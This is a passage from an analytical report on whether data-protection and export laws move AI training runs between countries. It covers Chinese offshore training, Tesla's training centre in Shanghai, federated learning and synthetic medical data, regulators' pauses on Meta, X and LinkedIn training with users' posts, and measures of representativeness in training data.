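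Patents can't show that a training run moved. A patent application identifies the applicant and the inventors, who may be in Munich while their chips are in Iowa. A fall in European applications could also mean that firms dropped projects rather than moved them.

Tomić and Dragičević, whose paper the London School of Economics published in July 2026, are much more sceptical that EU rules do damage. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare the EU with the United States before and after the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate and the AI Act. EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of them, and the EU did better than the United States in AI. They also tracked inventors to test the claim of a brain drain, and found a net flow of AI talent from the United States to the EU.

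The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Tomić and Dragičević compare whole economies, and the EU was spending heavily on technology over the same years, including €43 billion under its Chips Act. That money could have raised AI patenting even if the GDPR was holding it back. They themselves argue that regulation works best alongside subsidies, and that the GDPR came without any. Frey and colleagues compare applicants with different exposure to the GDPR, which better isolates its effect. Tomić and Dragičević test the GDPR using patents in privacy technology, where the EU's total fell relative to other countries but the number of high-quality patents rose. These results provide little evidence about training.

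Their best-known estimate is that the strictness of regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending, which is a smaller share of the economy in the EU than in the United States. The estimate uses 627 observations, each for one country in one year. They attribute the rest of the gap to structural differences, such as shallower capital markets, a different mix of industries and public research funding. If that is right, abolishing every rule that Draghi criticized would leave nearly all of the gap in place.

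The 2% figure is a weak guide to the effect of data law, because regulatory strictness covers far more than privacy, and research spending includes cars, drugs and aircraft. A calculation that separates regulation from capital could also count some of the harm from regulation under capital. For example, Demirer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the GDPR reduced investment in technology ventures.

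### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The clearest known case of developers moving training runs because of a law comes from China, and the law was a US restriction on exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the country. Chinese manufacturers can't replace those chips in nearly the same quantity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

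Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't import the chips could rent them abroad, in Malaysia for example, and use them over the internet. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took the position in 2009 that its rules didn't cover providing computing power over the internet, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

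Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved training of their latest language models offshore, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. People with direct knowledge said offshore training increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted even the weaker H20 chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The companies typically leased data centres from non-Chinese owners.

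The practice became common enough that data-centre staff call it "train abroad, infer at home", according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in a Chinese business magazine about the growing risks of using Southeast Asian computing. Companies do the heavy training overseas and use data centres in China to answer users' questions, which requires less powerful chips. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data-centre capacity grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, although Chinese customers account for only part of that.

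The location of an individual training run is harder to establish. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had used Nvidia's banned GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). Bloomberg found that Alibaba had supplied the 20,000-chip cluster used to train Kimi K3, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. People close to Moonshot said the chips were H200s, which China can import in limited numbers. Alibaba denied this and confirmed only that it had rented Moonshot some Nvidia capacity.

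Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, but the case meets all three parts of the test better than anything known about data law. The runs took place abroad, and the people involved gave chips as the reason. With enough chips, the developers would probably have trained at home. DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect, did so, according to the Irish Times. Some buyers brought chips into China instead of moving their runs abroad. Epoch AI has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled in through Malaysia.

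### What the Chinese case shows about data law

Chinese data law limited how much training moved abroad. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese companies may not take private data out of the country, so a company that customises a model on a Chinese client's data has to do that training in China. A developer could therefore pretrain a model in Malaysia and fine-tune it in Hangzhou for a Chinese bank. Strict data law kept the fine-tuning in China, whereas the relocation claim predicts that strict law drives training away. The law didn't stop pretraining from moving, presumably because developers can collect public web pages outside China and never have to export them.

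The destinations also had fairly permissive privacy laws. Singapore's, for example, lets companies collect publicly available personal data without consent. But a Singapore data-centre operator told the Financial Times that companies came because "you need the best chips", and none of the reports mentions privacy law as an attraction.

Developers moved because they couldn't get enough of the chips at home at any price and had no good substitute. Data law rarely puts a developer of a general-purpose model in that position, because the developer can leave out the European posts, use a filter, or rely on legitimate interest and hope that regulators agree. All of these are cheaper than moving.

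The United States has since announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid its limits on chip shipments, which took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

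"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the US government's scale of chip performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of the cluster that reportedly trained Kimi K3. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres linked to work as one, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading a run over several buildings. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

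The rule's stated aim is to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A week before the rule took effect, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report. They were worried about a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access. The House passed it in January by 369 to 22, and the Senate hasn't yet acted.

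It's too early to tell whether the runs will go back to China, move to data centres with chips from other suppliers, or continue under licences. But the change in approach matters for the argument about data law, because moving a run no longer avoids the restriction. The old position depended on whether hardware or software crossed a border, so a company could avoid it by keeping the chips in Johor and its engineers in Beijing. The new rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. BIS had already applied this test to direct exports, and its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a subsidiary outside China needs a licence if its ultimate parent is in China.

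Offshoring worked for Alibaba because American export law had a gap that European data law mostly doesn't have. Developers are in a position more like Alibaba's if the law they face applies only where the data are processed, or if they have no European customers and don't expect to want any. In those cases, relocation is a reasonable concern.

### The same argument about copyright

Relocation is a more realistic threat in copyright, because copyright law generally depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of its case in 2025 because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court then held that the model wasn't an infringing copy. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent the same outcome by requiring developers that offer general-purpose models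 in the EU to have a policy for respecting European copyright opt-outs, wherever they train, according to one of its recitals. But a permissive copyright law doesn't seem to attract much training by itself. Japan has allowed copying for machine learning under broad conditions since 2019, yet Epoch AI calls its role among AI clusters marginal.

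## When does training move to the data instead?

Chinese developers that pretrain models in Malaysia still fine-tune them in China when a client's private data can't leave the country. Data localisation, a legal duty to keep certain data or a copy of them inside a country, can lead developers to train where the data are. This happens only if the data are worth the cost of putting chips there and the developer can't get similar data elsewhere. The best-documented case is Tesla in China.

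### Tesla's Chinese driving video

Tesla trains its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), on video from its customers' cars, and does much of that training at a large data centre in Texas. In 2021 the Chinese government began to worry about Teslas filming Chinese streets. That March, military complexes started banning Teslas because of their cameras, according to Caixin's *Tesla Announces New Shanghai Data Center to Allay Concerns* (2021). In May the internet regulator published draft rules on car data. Two weeks later Tesla announced that it had built a data centre in Shanghai, where it would store all data from the cars it sells in mainland China.

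Tesla made this promise before the law required it. The final rules took effect on 1 October 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021). Carmakers must store "important data" in China and can send it abroad only after a government security assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke says important data includes traffic near military sites and any outside video that shows faces and number plates, so an ordinary clip from a Shanghai street would usually qualify. The rules therefore put Tesla's most useful training material under the strictest procedure, though they didn't ban exports outright.

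The draft's first article, in DigiChina's *Several Provisions on the Management of Automobile Data Security (Draft for Comment)* (2021), names national security and the public interest as aims alongside privacy. Mapping law was a further obstacle. Euronews (2022) reported that the Ministry of Natural Resources had told carmakers that year to get a mapping licence or hire a licensed company to handle their geographic data. The lawyers Duan, Wang and Zuo explain that a 2024 notice from the same ministry counts video from a car's outside cameras as geographic data. Any such data used for navigation or maps must go straight from the car to a licensed mapping company, and nobody else may have access. Exporting the data requires approval under mapping law as well as the security assessment. Tesla would therefore have needed permission even if it had blurred every face and number plate, because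 the video would still show where things are.

In January 2025, Tesla (2025) told investors that it was working on launching FSD in China that year. On a call with them, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that China wouldn't let Tesla take training video out of the country and that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China" (Hetzner, 2025). Musk didn't name the American rule, but he probably meant the export controls on advanced chips. These limit what Tesla can install in Shanghai but don't forbid a carmaker from training driving software there. His remark also doesn't make clear whether Tesla had applied for a security assessment and failed.

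To work around this, Tesla trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet, which gave it far less to learn from than its own cars would have. Musk said bus lanes, which Chinese drivers may use only at certain hours, were one of the biggest challenges. Tesla launched a limited version of the software in China in February 2025 but soon had to suspend it and wait for regulators' approval. Two Chinese agencies tightened the rules for approving and updating driver-assistance software the same month, according to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, so Tesla might have had to wait even with perfect training data.

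A year later Tesla put computers where the data were. In February 2026 its vice-president Grace Tao confirmed that the company was running an AI training centre in China and said that its assisted-driving data didn't need to leave the country. She gave no location, cost or computing capacity, according to Electrek's *Tesla now has AI training capability in China*. TechNode's *Tesla insider says reports of Shanghai FSD data center shutdown are untrue* (2026) places the centre in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, but cites only "public information". Gasgoo, a trade publication, says in *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle* that Tesla built the centre to comply with the 2024 mapping notice. Tao's remark about data makes that plausible, though Tesla also had a commercial reason, since Chinese rivals had been training on local video all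 along.

Exporting the video wasn't getting much easier. In the same month, the government published guidelines on sending car data abroad. According to Huld in *China’s New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, records of how drivers steer and brake count as important data if a developer combines them with outside images and the result could reveal, for example, a military site or at least a month of traffic across a whole prefecture. The guidelines also apply China's usual rule on remote access to car data, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*.

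On 4 December 2026 Tesla began rolling out an upgrade that can drive on Chinese city streets while the driver supervises. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this a regulatory breakthrough, but TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) notes that it doesn't prove regulators have given the broader approval Musk wants. Neither report says where Tesla trained the new version, and Reuters couldn't establish which version it was. The order of events fits the idea that training in Lingang made the upgrade possible, but nobody has confirmed it.

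Even so, the Tesla case is better evidence that training moves to the data than anyone has produced that strict law drives training away. A Tesla executive said on the record that a data rule kept the company from training on its Chinese data in the US, and Tesla then built a training centre in China. Probably only part of the work moved. The cheapest approach would be to bring in weights trained in Texas and fine-tune them on Chinese video, though Tesla hasn't said whether it does this. It is also unclear whether the resulting weights could go back to Texas.

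Tesla could do this because it owned all the video and had the money. It expected to invest more than $20 billion worldwide in 2026. It also had a large market to protect, with almost 390,000 cars sold in China in the first ten months of the year. A carmaker with a hundredth of those sales would more likely go without Chinese data.

### Three hospitals and one model

Each hospital holds only some of the scans that a good model needs. Federated learning lets hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own data. The standard method is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017.

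Suppose hospitals in Stockholm, Boston and Shanghai have 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 chest scans, and want a model that detects lung disease. A coordinator in Stockholm runs the following loop:

1. It sends all three hospitals the same starting weights.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans for a while, which changes the weights.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights to the coordinator and keeps its scans.
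4. The coordinator averages the three sets of weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of scans, and sends the result out for the next round.

In symbols, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ is the number of scans at hospital $k$, $n$ is the total number of scans, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of weights that hospital $k$ sends back in this round. If a single weight starts at 0.50 and local training changes it to 0.60 in Stockholm, 0.40 in Boston and 0.90 in Shanghai, the new shared value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. The coordinator does the same for every weight in the model, and the hospitals may repeat the loop for hundreds of rounds.

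Shanghai's value was far from the others, but it barely moved the average. If Shanghai's scanners or patients differ a lot from the rest, the hospitals' weights diverge each round, and the shared model can end up worse than one trained on pooled scans. The loss is often small. In a 2020 test on brain scans from ten institutions, the shared model reached 99% of the quality of a pooled model.

The scans stay in their own countries, but the model's weights cross borders in every round and can leak information about the scans. Researchers at MIT showed in 2019 that someone who sees the changes a model makes while learning from a few images can sometimes reconstruct those images almost exactly. Reconstruction is harder when each hospital trains on thousands of scans before reporting back. The hospitals can also hide their individual contributions by having each pair agree on a random number that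 one adds and the other subtracts, so the coordinator sees three meaningless values whose total is still correct. This protection is weak with only three hospitals, because any two that cooperate can subtract their own values from the total and recover the third's. A stronger protection, differential privacy, adds noise to the updates so that no single patient has much influence on them. The noise reduces accuracy, usually most for rare conditions.

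Federated learning therefore reduces the transfer problem but doesn't remove it. The updates would still have to pass the EDPB's test for anonymous models. The shared model, trained partly on Boston's scans, is also sent to Shanghai each round. Boston's 30,000 patients exceed the American threshold for bulk health records, so the hospital's lawyers would have reason to worry if the model could reproduce their scans. Each hospital also still needs a legal basis for training on its own scans. A company that designs the project may share responsibility for it under the GDPR, since the Court of Justice held in 2018 that a joint controller needn't have access to the data.

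A 2024 review of 612 medical studies of federated learning found that only about 5% involved real-life use. One of the largest recent projects, the Cancer AI Alliance, opened a platform in October 2025 that sends models between cancer centres, all in the United States, which together hold data on more than a million patients. The best-known medical project across borders, a 2022 study of brain tumours, had 71 sites on six continents but only 6,314 patients. Its model was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target than one trained on public data. International projects seem to stay small despite such gains because each site needs its own lawyers, engineers and ethics approval, and federated learning does not reduce that work.

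### Sending the model to the records

If one institution holds enough data, the developer doesn't need to average model updates from several. It can send its code, or a partly trained model, into a secure processing environment like those the European Health Data Space will use. Staff there check whatever the developer wants to take out.

The largest recent example is Foresight, a model that researchers in London trained inside NHS England's secure environment. It learned to predict what would happen to patients next from the de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. The records and the model's weights both stayed inside. In June 2025, a month after the project became widely known, NHS England paused it because doctors' organisations objected that nobody had consulted them about this use of family doctors' records, which the NHS had gathered for Covid-19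 research. Keeping the data in place had solved the security problem but not the doctors' question of whether this use was allowed.

Delphi-2M, a model that forecasts the risk of more than 1,000 diseases, shows how this can work between countries. Its developers trained it on data from about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, a British research collection, and published the results in *Nature* in September 2025. Danish colleagues received the weights and tested the unchanged model on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, without those records leaving the country. This was easy partly because the model has only about two million weights, and testing takes much less computing than training.

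Data leaks from a secure environment mainly through the outputs that leave it. Staff who check these outputs are used to tables, where they can spot a row that describes only two patients and remove it. They can't check a billion model weights this way, so they have to attack the model to see what data it reveals, or refuse to release it. If they refuse, as with Foresight, a foreign developer can use the model only inside the environment, which is of little use for a commercial product.

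Moving training to the data also has drawbacks. The environment needs enough chips for training, and many environments were built for statistics. A developer's engineers abroad can't simply log in to see why the model misreads certain scans, because remote access counts as a transfer, so local staff have to investigate. Accuracy needn't suffer, since the model trains on the real records, but it can't learn from patients in other countries unless it is also trained where their records are held.

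Under the Health Data Space regulation, the bodies that grant permits to use health records must keep and process those records in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. From 2029, a company that wants to train on records from several member states will therefore have to use computers there, even if its own chips are elsewhere.

### Artificial patients

A hospital can also train a generative model on its records, use it to produce artificial patient records with similar patterns, and send only those abroad. The artificial records count as anonymous only if nobody can learn about real patients from them.

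Theresa Stadler and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, found in 2022 that synthetic data either failed to protect some individuals or lost much of their usefulness. For example, if one patient in Stockholm has a very rare combination of illnesses, a generator that reproduces the combination may reveal that the patient was in the dataset. If the generator leaves it out, a foreign developer can't learn about it from the synthetic data. Synthetic data therefore convey common patterns better than unusual cases, but developers often want data from more hospitals because of the unusual cases.

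Artificial data that captures only common patterns can still be enough to train a model. Researchers used Delphi-2M to generate artificial medical histories, then trained a second model only on those. It scored about three percentage points lower than the original on a standard measure, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to someone who develops a disease than to someone who doesn't. In finance, the payments network Swift reported in 2025 that it had tested federated learning with 13 banks on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model caught known fraud about twice as well as one trained on a single bank's data. This was one of the largest recent trials of its kind, but the banks hadn't yet trained on their customers' real payments.

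Synthetic records may be most useful for preparing code that will later run on real data. England's Simulacrum, an artificial copy of the national cancer registry, lets outside researchers write and debug their code on invented patients. Staff with access then run the finished code on the real records. A foreign developer who cannot log in to a secure environment could work the same way, which would remove much of the inconvenience.

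### Why web pretraining stays where the chips are

All three methods suit models trained on data that few organisations hold and nobody can copy freely, such as scans, payments and driving video. It also helps if the model is small, because it is quicker to send. An X-ray model with 100 million weights takes up about 200 megabytes at two bytes per weight, which a hospital can send in under two seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and would take more than four hours to send once.

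Long transfer times don't completely rule out training across distant sites, because a developer can let each site train for longer between rounds. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a language model with ten billion weights on machines on three continents, using a method closely related to federated averaging. But the company did this to combine scattered chips, and every site had access to the training text.

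That is also why frontier developers have little reason to bring pretraining to the data. They can already copy public web pages from anywhere, so splitting a run between countries would add delay and engineering work without adding any text. They do train on a lot of synthetic text, but mostly because it is cleaner or harder than scraped text, and seldom because of transfer rules.

Data localisation affects AI developers mainly when they fine-tune models for customers whose records can't leave the country. Fine-tuning takes far fewer chips than pretraining, so a developer can rent them in the customer's country or install the model on the customer's own computers.

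## How have companies changed the data they use from country to country?

A company that owns a social network knows roughly where each user lives, so it can respond to a strict regulator by leaving that country's users out of its training data. It does not have to move any chips or records. Meta, X and LinkedIn all excluded users this way in 2024, and none is known to have moved a training run as a result.

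If the company never uses the posts, that is an exclusion, and the whole group of people who wrote them is missing from the training data of all its later models. If it uses them a year later, that is only a delay, because the posts are still on its servers and can go into the next model. With an opt-out, the company uses everyone's posts except those of people who object. The objectors are scattered and probably few, so their country is still in the data.

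### Meta in the EU and Britain

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its Llama models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The posts went back to 2007, and the policy was to take effect on 26 June (Arnal, 2025, *AI at Risk in the EU*). Writing for Meta, Fratta (2024) explained in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that the company would use adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions, but not private messages between friends and family or anything from the accounts of under-18s. Meta had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form. If someone objected before training began, Meta promised to leave their data out of that round and all later ones.

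noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the Irish authority's request. noyb (2024) says that the Irish had first accepted the plan and then made a U-turn when other national authorities pushed back. Meta also held back its AI assistant from Europe, arguing that without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience".

The pause also covered Britain, where the ICO had made its own requests, but it ended much sooner there. In September 2024, Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) announced that training on British adults' public posts would begin in the coming months. Meta had made the objection form simpler and easier to find, and it honoured the objections it had already received. Arnal notes that the ICO gave no formal approval. The ICO let Meta go ahead on legitimate interest, the legal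 ground Meta had claimed from the start.

After the EDPB's opinion in December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviewed Meta's revised AI training plan with the other EU national authorities. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta gave people longer notice, let them object inside its apps, and improved its filtering and de-identification. Training was due to start on 27 May 2025, and the Cologne court refused to stop it.

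By then Meta was using more data than it had planned in 2024. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta said it would also train on people's conversations with its AI assistant, which Fratta had mentioned only as a future possibility. Iceland's public-services portal, Ísland.is, warned users in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025) that the training would cover existing public posts as well as new ones. So Meta lost little data by pausing for more than eleven months, apart from posts that people had deleted, made private or objected to in the meantime. But if Meta kept its word, the models it trained during the pause, including Llama 4, released in April 2025, used no posts from EU users' accounts.

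Meta told Europeans that they could object "at any time", but noyb complained that Meta honoured the right to object only if people used it before training started. Both may be partly right, because an objection can keep someone's posts out of the next training run whenever it arrives, but not out of finished models. Instead of filling in a form, users could also make all their posts private. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) complained that Meta should have asked for explicit consent rather than making users opt out.

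Elsewhere, users sometimes had no choice. In September 2024, a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that Australians couldn't opt out as Europeans could, and attributed the difference to Europe's privacy law. Users' rights still differed in October 2026, when Meta announced new terms on using people's data for AI. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, writes that users in the UK and EU can object to certain uses "for now".

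### Brazil's two-month ban

Meta's new policy of training AI on users' posts and photos took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024, and Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop six days later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains why. The ANPD rejected legitimate interest as the legal basis because posts and photos can reveal someone's religion or politics. It also thought that people who had posted for friends and family, often years earlier, couldn't have expected their posts to be used to train AI.

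It also compared how Meta treated Brazilians and Europeans. Meta had notified EU users by email and in its apps, while Brazilians could learn of the change only by looking up the privacy policy. They then needed eight steps to reach the objection form.

The ANPD confirmed the ban on 10 July because Meta had offered improvements without dates. On 30 August it lifted the ban on using adults' data but kept it for under-18s, after Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days in advance and to give users and non-users an easier way to object. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the decisions leave open whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' posts before July, and what should happen to that data if it had.

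Meta also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that July, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. As in Europe, the company both stopped using data and withheld a product.

### The posts X agreed to delete

On 7 May 2024 X added a setting that let it train its chatbot Grok on users' public posts and their conversations with Grok. The setting was on by default (Evans and Nance, *Recent Regulatory Developments in Training Artificial Intelligence Models Under the GDPR*). The public noticed only in July. On 8 August Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court in Dublin, the first time it had used its emergency power to do so. The judge was concerned that X had introduced protections months after it started using the data, and had not given them to everyone at once (Data Protection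 Commission, 2024). X suspended its use of the data that day and made the commitment permanent on 4 September.

Press reports differ on what X gave up. Euronews (2024) reported that X had agreed to permanently stop collecting EU users' data for AI training. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) described a narrower undertaking, which covered the European posts that X had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. X's lawyer said the company had already deleted that data. The dates refer to when X processed the posts, so a post from 2015 could be among them.

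X therefore excluded one batch of data, and the undertaking as reported didn't stop it from training on posts it collected later. The Irish authority has since opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts for Grok. The undertaking also covered only the data. Neither the authority nor the Irish Times mentions any duty to retrain a model, although the judge had remarked in August that X seemed to be using the posts for the first version of Grok.

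In December 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, barred X from training AI on the data of its users under 18 in Brazil and from passing that data to others for training, according to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024).

### LinkedIn, Microsoft and Google

In September 2024, LinkedIn members discovered that the company, which Microsoft owns, was training AI models on their data. LinkedIn said it wasn't doing so in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, though no regulator had ordered it to exclude them. It suspended training on UK members' data after the Information Commissioner's Office raised concerns, according to The Independent's *LinkedIn suspends training of AI models using UK user data*. Members elsewhere could opt out.

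After excluding it for almost 14 months, LinkedIn started using data from the EU, the UK and Switzerland on 3 November 2025, along with data from Canada and Hong Kong, on the basis of legitimate interest. *LinkedIn to expand AI training to EU and UK* (Tar, 2025) reported the change in September. After the Irish Data Protection Commission objected, LinkedIn used fewer kinds of personal data from a shorter period than it had planned, and filtered out potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade-union content. The commission doesn't say how many years of posts LinkedIn dropped. It stresses in its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) that it hasn't approved the training, only decided not to intervene for now.

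LinkedIn's case is thus mostly one of delay, and to a lesser extent of exclusion. Opting out late may not help members much, since the choice applies only to data collected afterwards, according to TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to start to train its AI on member profiles*.

Other exclusions get less attention because nobody went to court over them. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* said that the company wouldn't train its Copilot assistant on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice". *The great personal data training pipeline* (Wall, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, says that Google trains on what developers send to the free version of its API, except in Europe.

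The Irish authority also announced in 2026 that several big technology companies, which it didn't name, had committed not to train on private emails and messages in Europe (Telecompaper, *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*). This commitment may not make the data they use from Europe different from the data they use from other countries. Meta, for example, had already said that it didn't train on private messages with friends and family.

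| Users left out | How long | Legal pressure | Did the company use the data later? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: adults in the EU and EEA | June 2024 to May 2025 | Request from the Irish authority after complaints in 11 countries | Yes, including old posts | Delay, then opt-out |
| Meta: adults in the UK | June 2024 until training resumed after September 2024 | Requests from the ICO | Yes | Delay, then opt-out |
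| Meta: adults in Brazil | July and August 2024 | Emergency order | Free to do so from 30 August 2024 | Delay, then opt-out |
| Meta: under-18s in Brazil | From July 2024, with no end date | The same order | Still barred when the order for adults ended | Exclusion |
| X: one batch of EU and EEA posts | Permanently | High Court case | No, X said it had deleted them | Exclusion of that batch |
| X: under-18s in Brazil | From December 2024, with no end date | Order | Barred | Exclusion |
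| LinkedIn: members in the EU, EEA and Switzerland | September 2024 to November 2025 | Concern about the GDPR, no order | Yes, but less than planned | Delay with some exclusion, then opt-out |
| LinkedIn: members in the UK | September 2024 to November 2025 | Concerns from the ICO | Yes | Delay, then opt-out |
| Microsoft Copilot: consumers in the EEA | "Until further notice" | Privacy law, no known order | Unclear | Exclusion or delay |
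| Google's free developer interface: users in Europe | Still in place in September 2026 | No known order | No | Exclusion |

### Did fragmented decisions keep European data out?

Forty-nine executives, researchers and others published an open letter on 19 September 2024 criticising European regulators (Ericsson, *Open letter*, 2024). Meta coordinated the letter, and its signatories included Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Spotify and Ericsson. They argued that companies won't invest tens of billions of euros in AI for Europeans without knowing which data they may use. They wrote that regulatory decisions had become "fragmented and unpredictable", and that the next open models therefore "won't understand or reflect European knowledge, culture or languages". The signatories asked for quick and consistent decisions under a "modern interpretation" of the GDPR, not for its repeal.

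Even Max Schrems told Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, that the companies were "absolutely right" about conflicting views among the authorities. Arnal, of the Brussels think tank CEPS, counts 46 potentially different views, from the 27 member states, the 16 German states, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

But noyb denied that this had kept the data out, since Meta could have asked its users for consent at any time. It argued in May 2025 that if 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users agreed, the company would have plenty of text to learn the EU's languages. It added that OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, had built better models without any social media data.

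Meta's own case is the best evidence for the letter. The company wanted the same kind of data under nearly identical law in Britain and the EU, but it got an answer in Britain after three months and could start in the EU only after more than eleven. noyb's account is also consistent with the letter, since it describes the Irish authority changing course under pressure from other authorities.

Legal fragmentation explains the other cases less well. LinkedIn resumed training in Britain on the same day as in the EU, although the ICO can decide without consulting 27 countries. Brazil has a single authority and a single law, but it still stopped Meta for two months. The Irish authority objected that X had introduced safeguards too late, an objection that would have applied equally under fully harmonised EU law. By November 2025 both Meta and LinkedIn were training on Europeans' data, so the gap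 predicted in the letter turned out to be mostly a delay.

None of the three companies tried asking for consent, so we can't tell from these cases whether it would have worked. noyb gives no evidence that 10% of users would have agreed. Those who agreed might also differ from those who didn't, and users can't consent on behalf of other people in their photos. Still, noyb is right that the GDPR didn't require companies to leave Europeans out altogether, and Meta chose to wait for a ruling that it didn't need consent.

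The cases undermine Meta's claim that it couldn't offer its assistant in Europe without European posts. X and LinkedIn kept offering their AI there while leaving European users' data out of training. Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it was due to start training on EU users' posts.

### Web text rarely has a country

All these companies could sort their data by country because their users have accounts, but a scraped page usually doesn't show which country its author is in. A comment in French may come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, and a comment in English on an American forum may come from Stockholm. A developer could drop every address ending in .fr, but it would lose French newspapers and public records while keeping everything French people write on sites ending in .com.

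Developers seem to filter web text mainly by language and quality, and no large developer is known to remove Europeans' data from it. This is an inference from how scraping works and from the fact that few developers describe their filters in detail. It fits Fratta's complaint in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data while regulators were asking Meta to wait.

The pause at Meta also covered only posts on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024, a month after it began, Meta released Llama 3.1, which officially supported French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Meta did not need Europeans' posts to train a model in those languages, although the model may have been weaker on the slang and local references that Meta said it wanted from the posts.

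## Are people under stricter laws less well represented in training data?

Meta's Llama 3.1 handled French and German even though it was trained without EU users' posts, so leaving out one source doesn't necessarily remove a population from the training data. To tell when it does, researchers need to measure representativeness, which is how closely the people in a dataset match the people the model will be used on.

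A simple measure of representation is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the people the model will serve. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 0.1 means the group has a tenth of the records its size would justify.

Suppose a company wants to sell a lung-disease model in two regions with equal populations. It has 9,500 patient records from the north and 500 from the south, where hospitals need every patient's consent. Dividing each region's share of the records by its share of the population gives a ratio of 1.9 for the north and 0.1 for the south.

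The company can reweight the records, so that each southern one counts 10 times and each northern one about half a time (0.526). The regions then have equal influence, but the south still consists of the same 500 patients, and any oddity among them now counts tenfold. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

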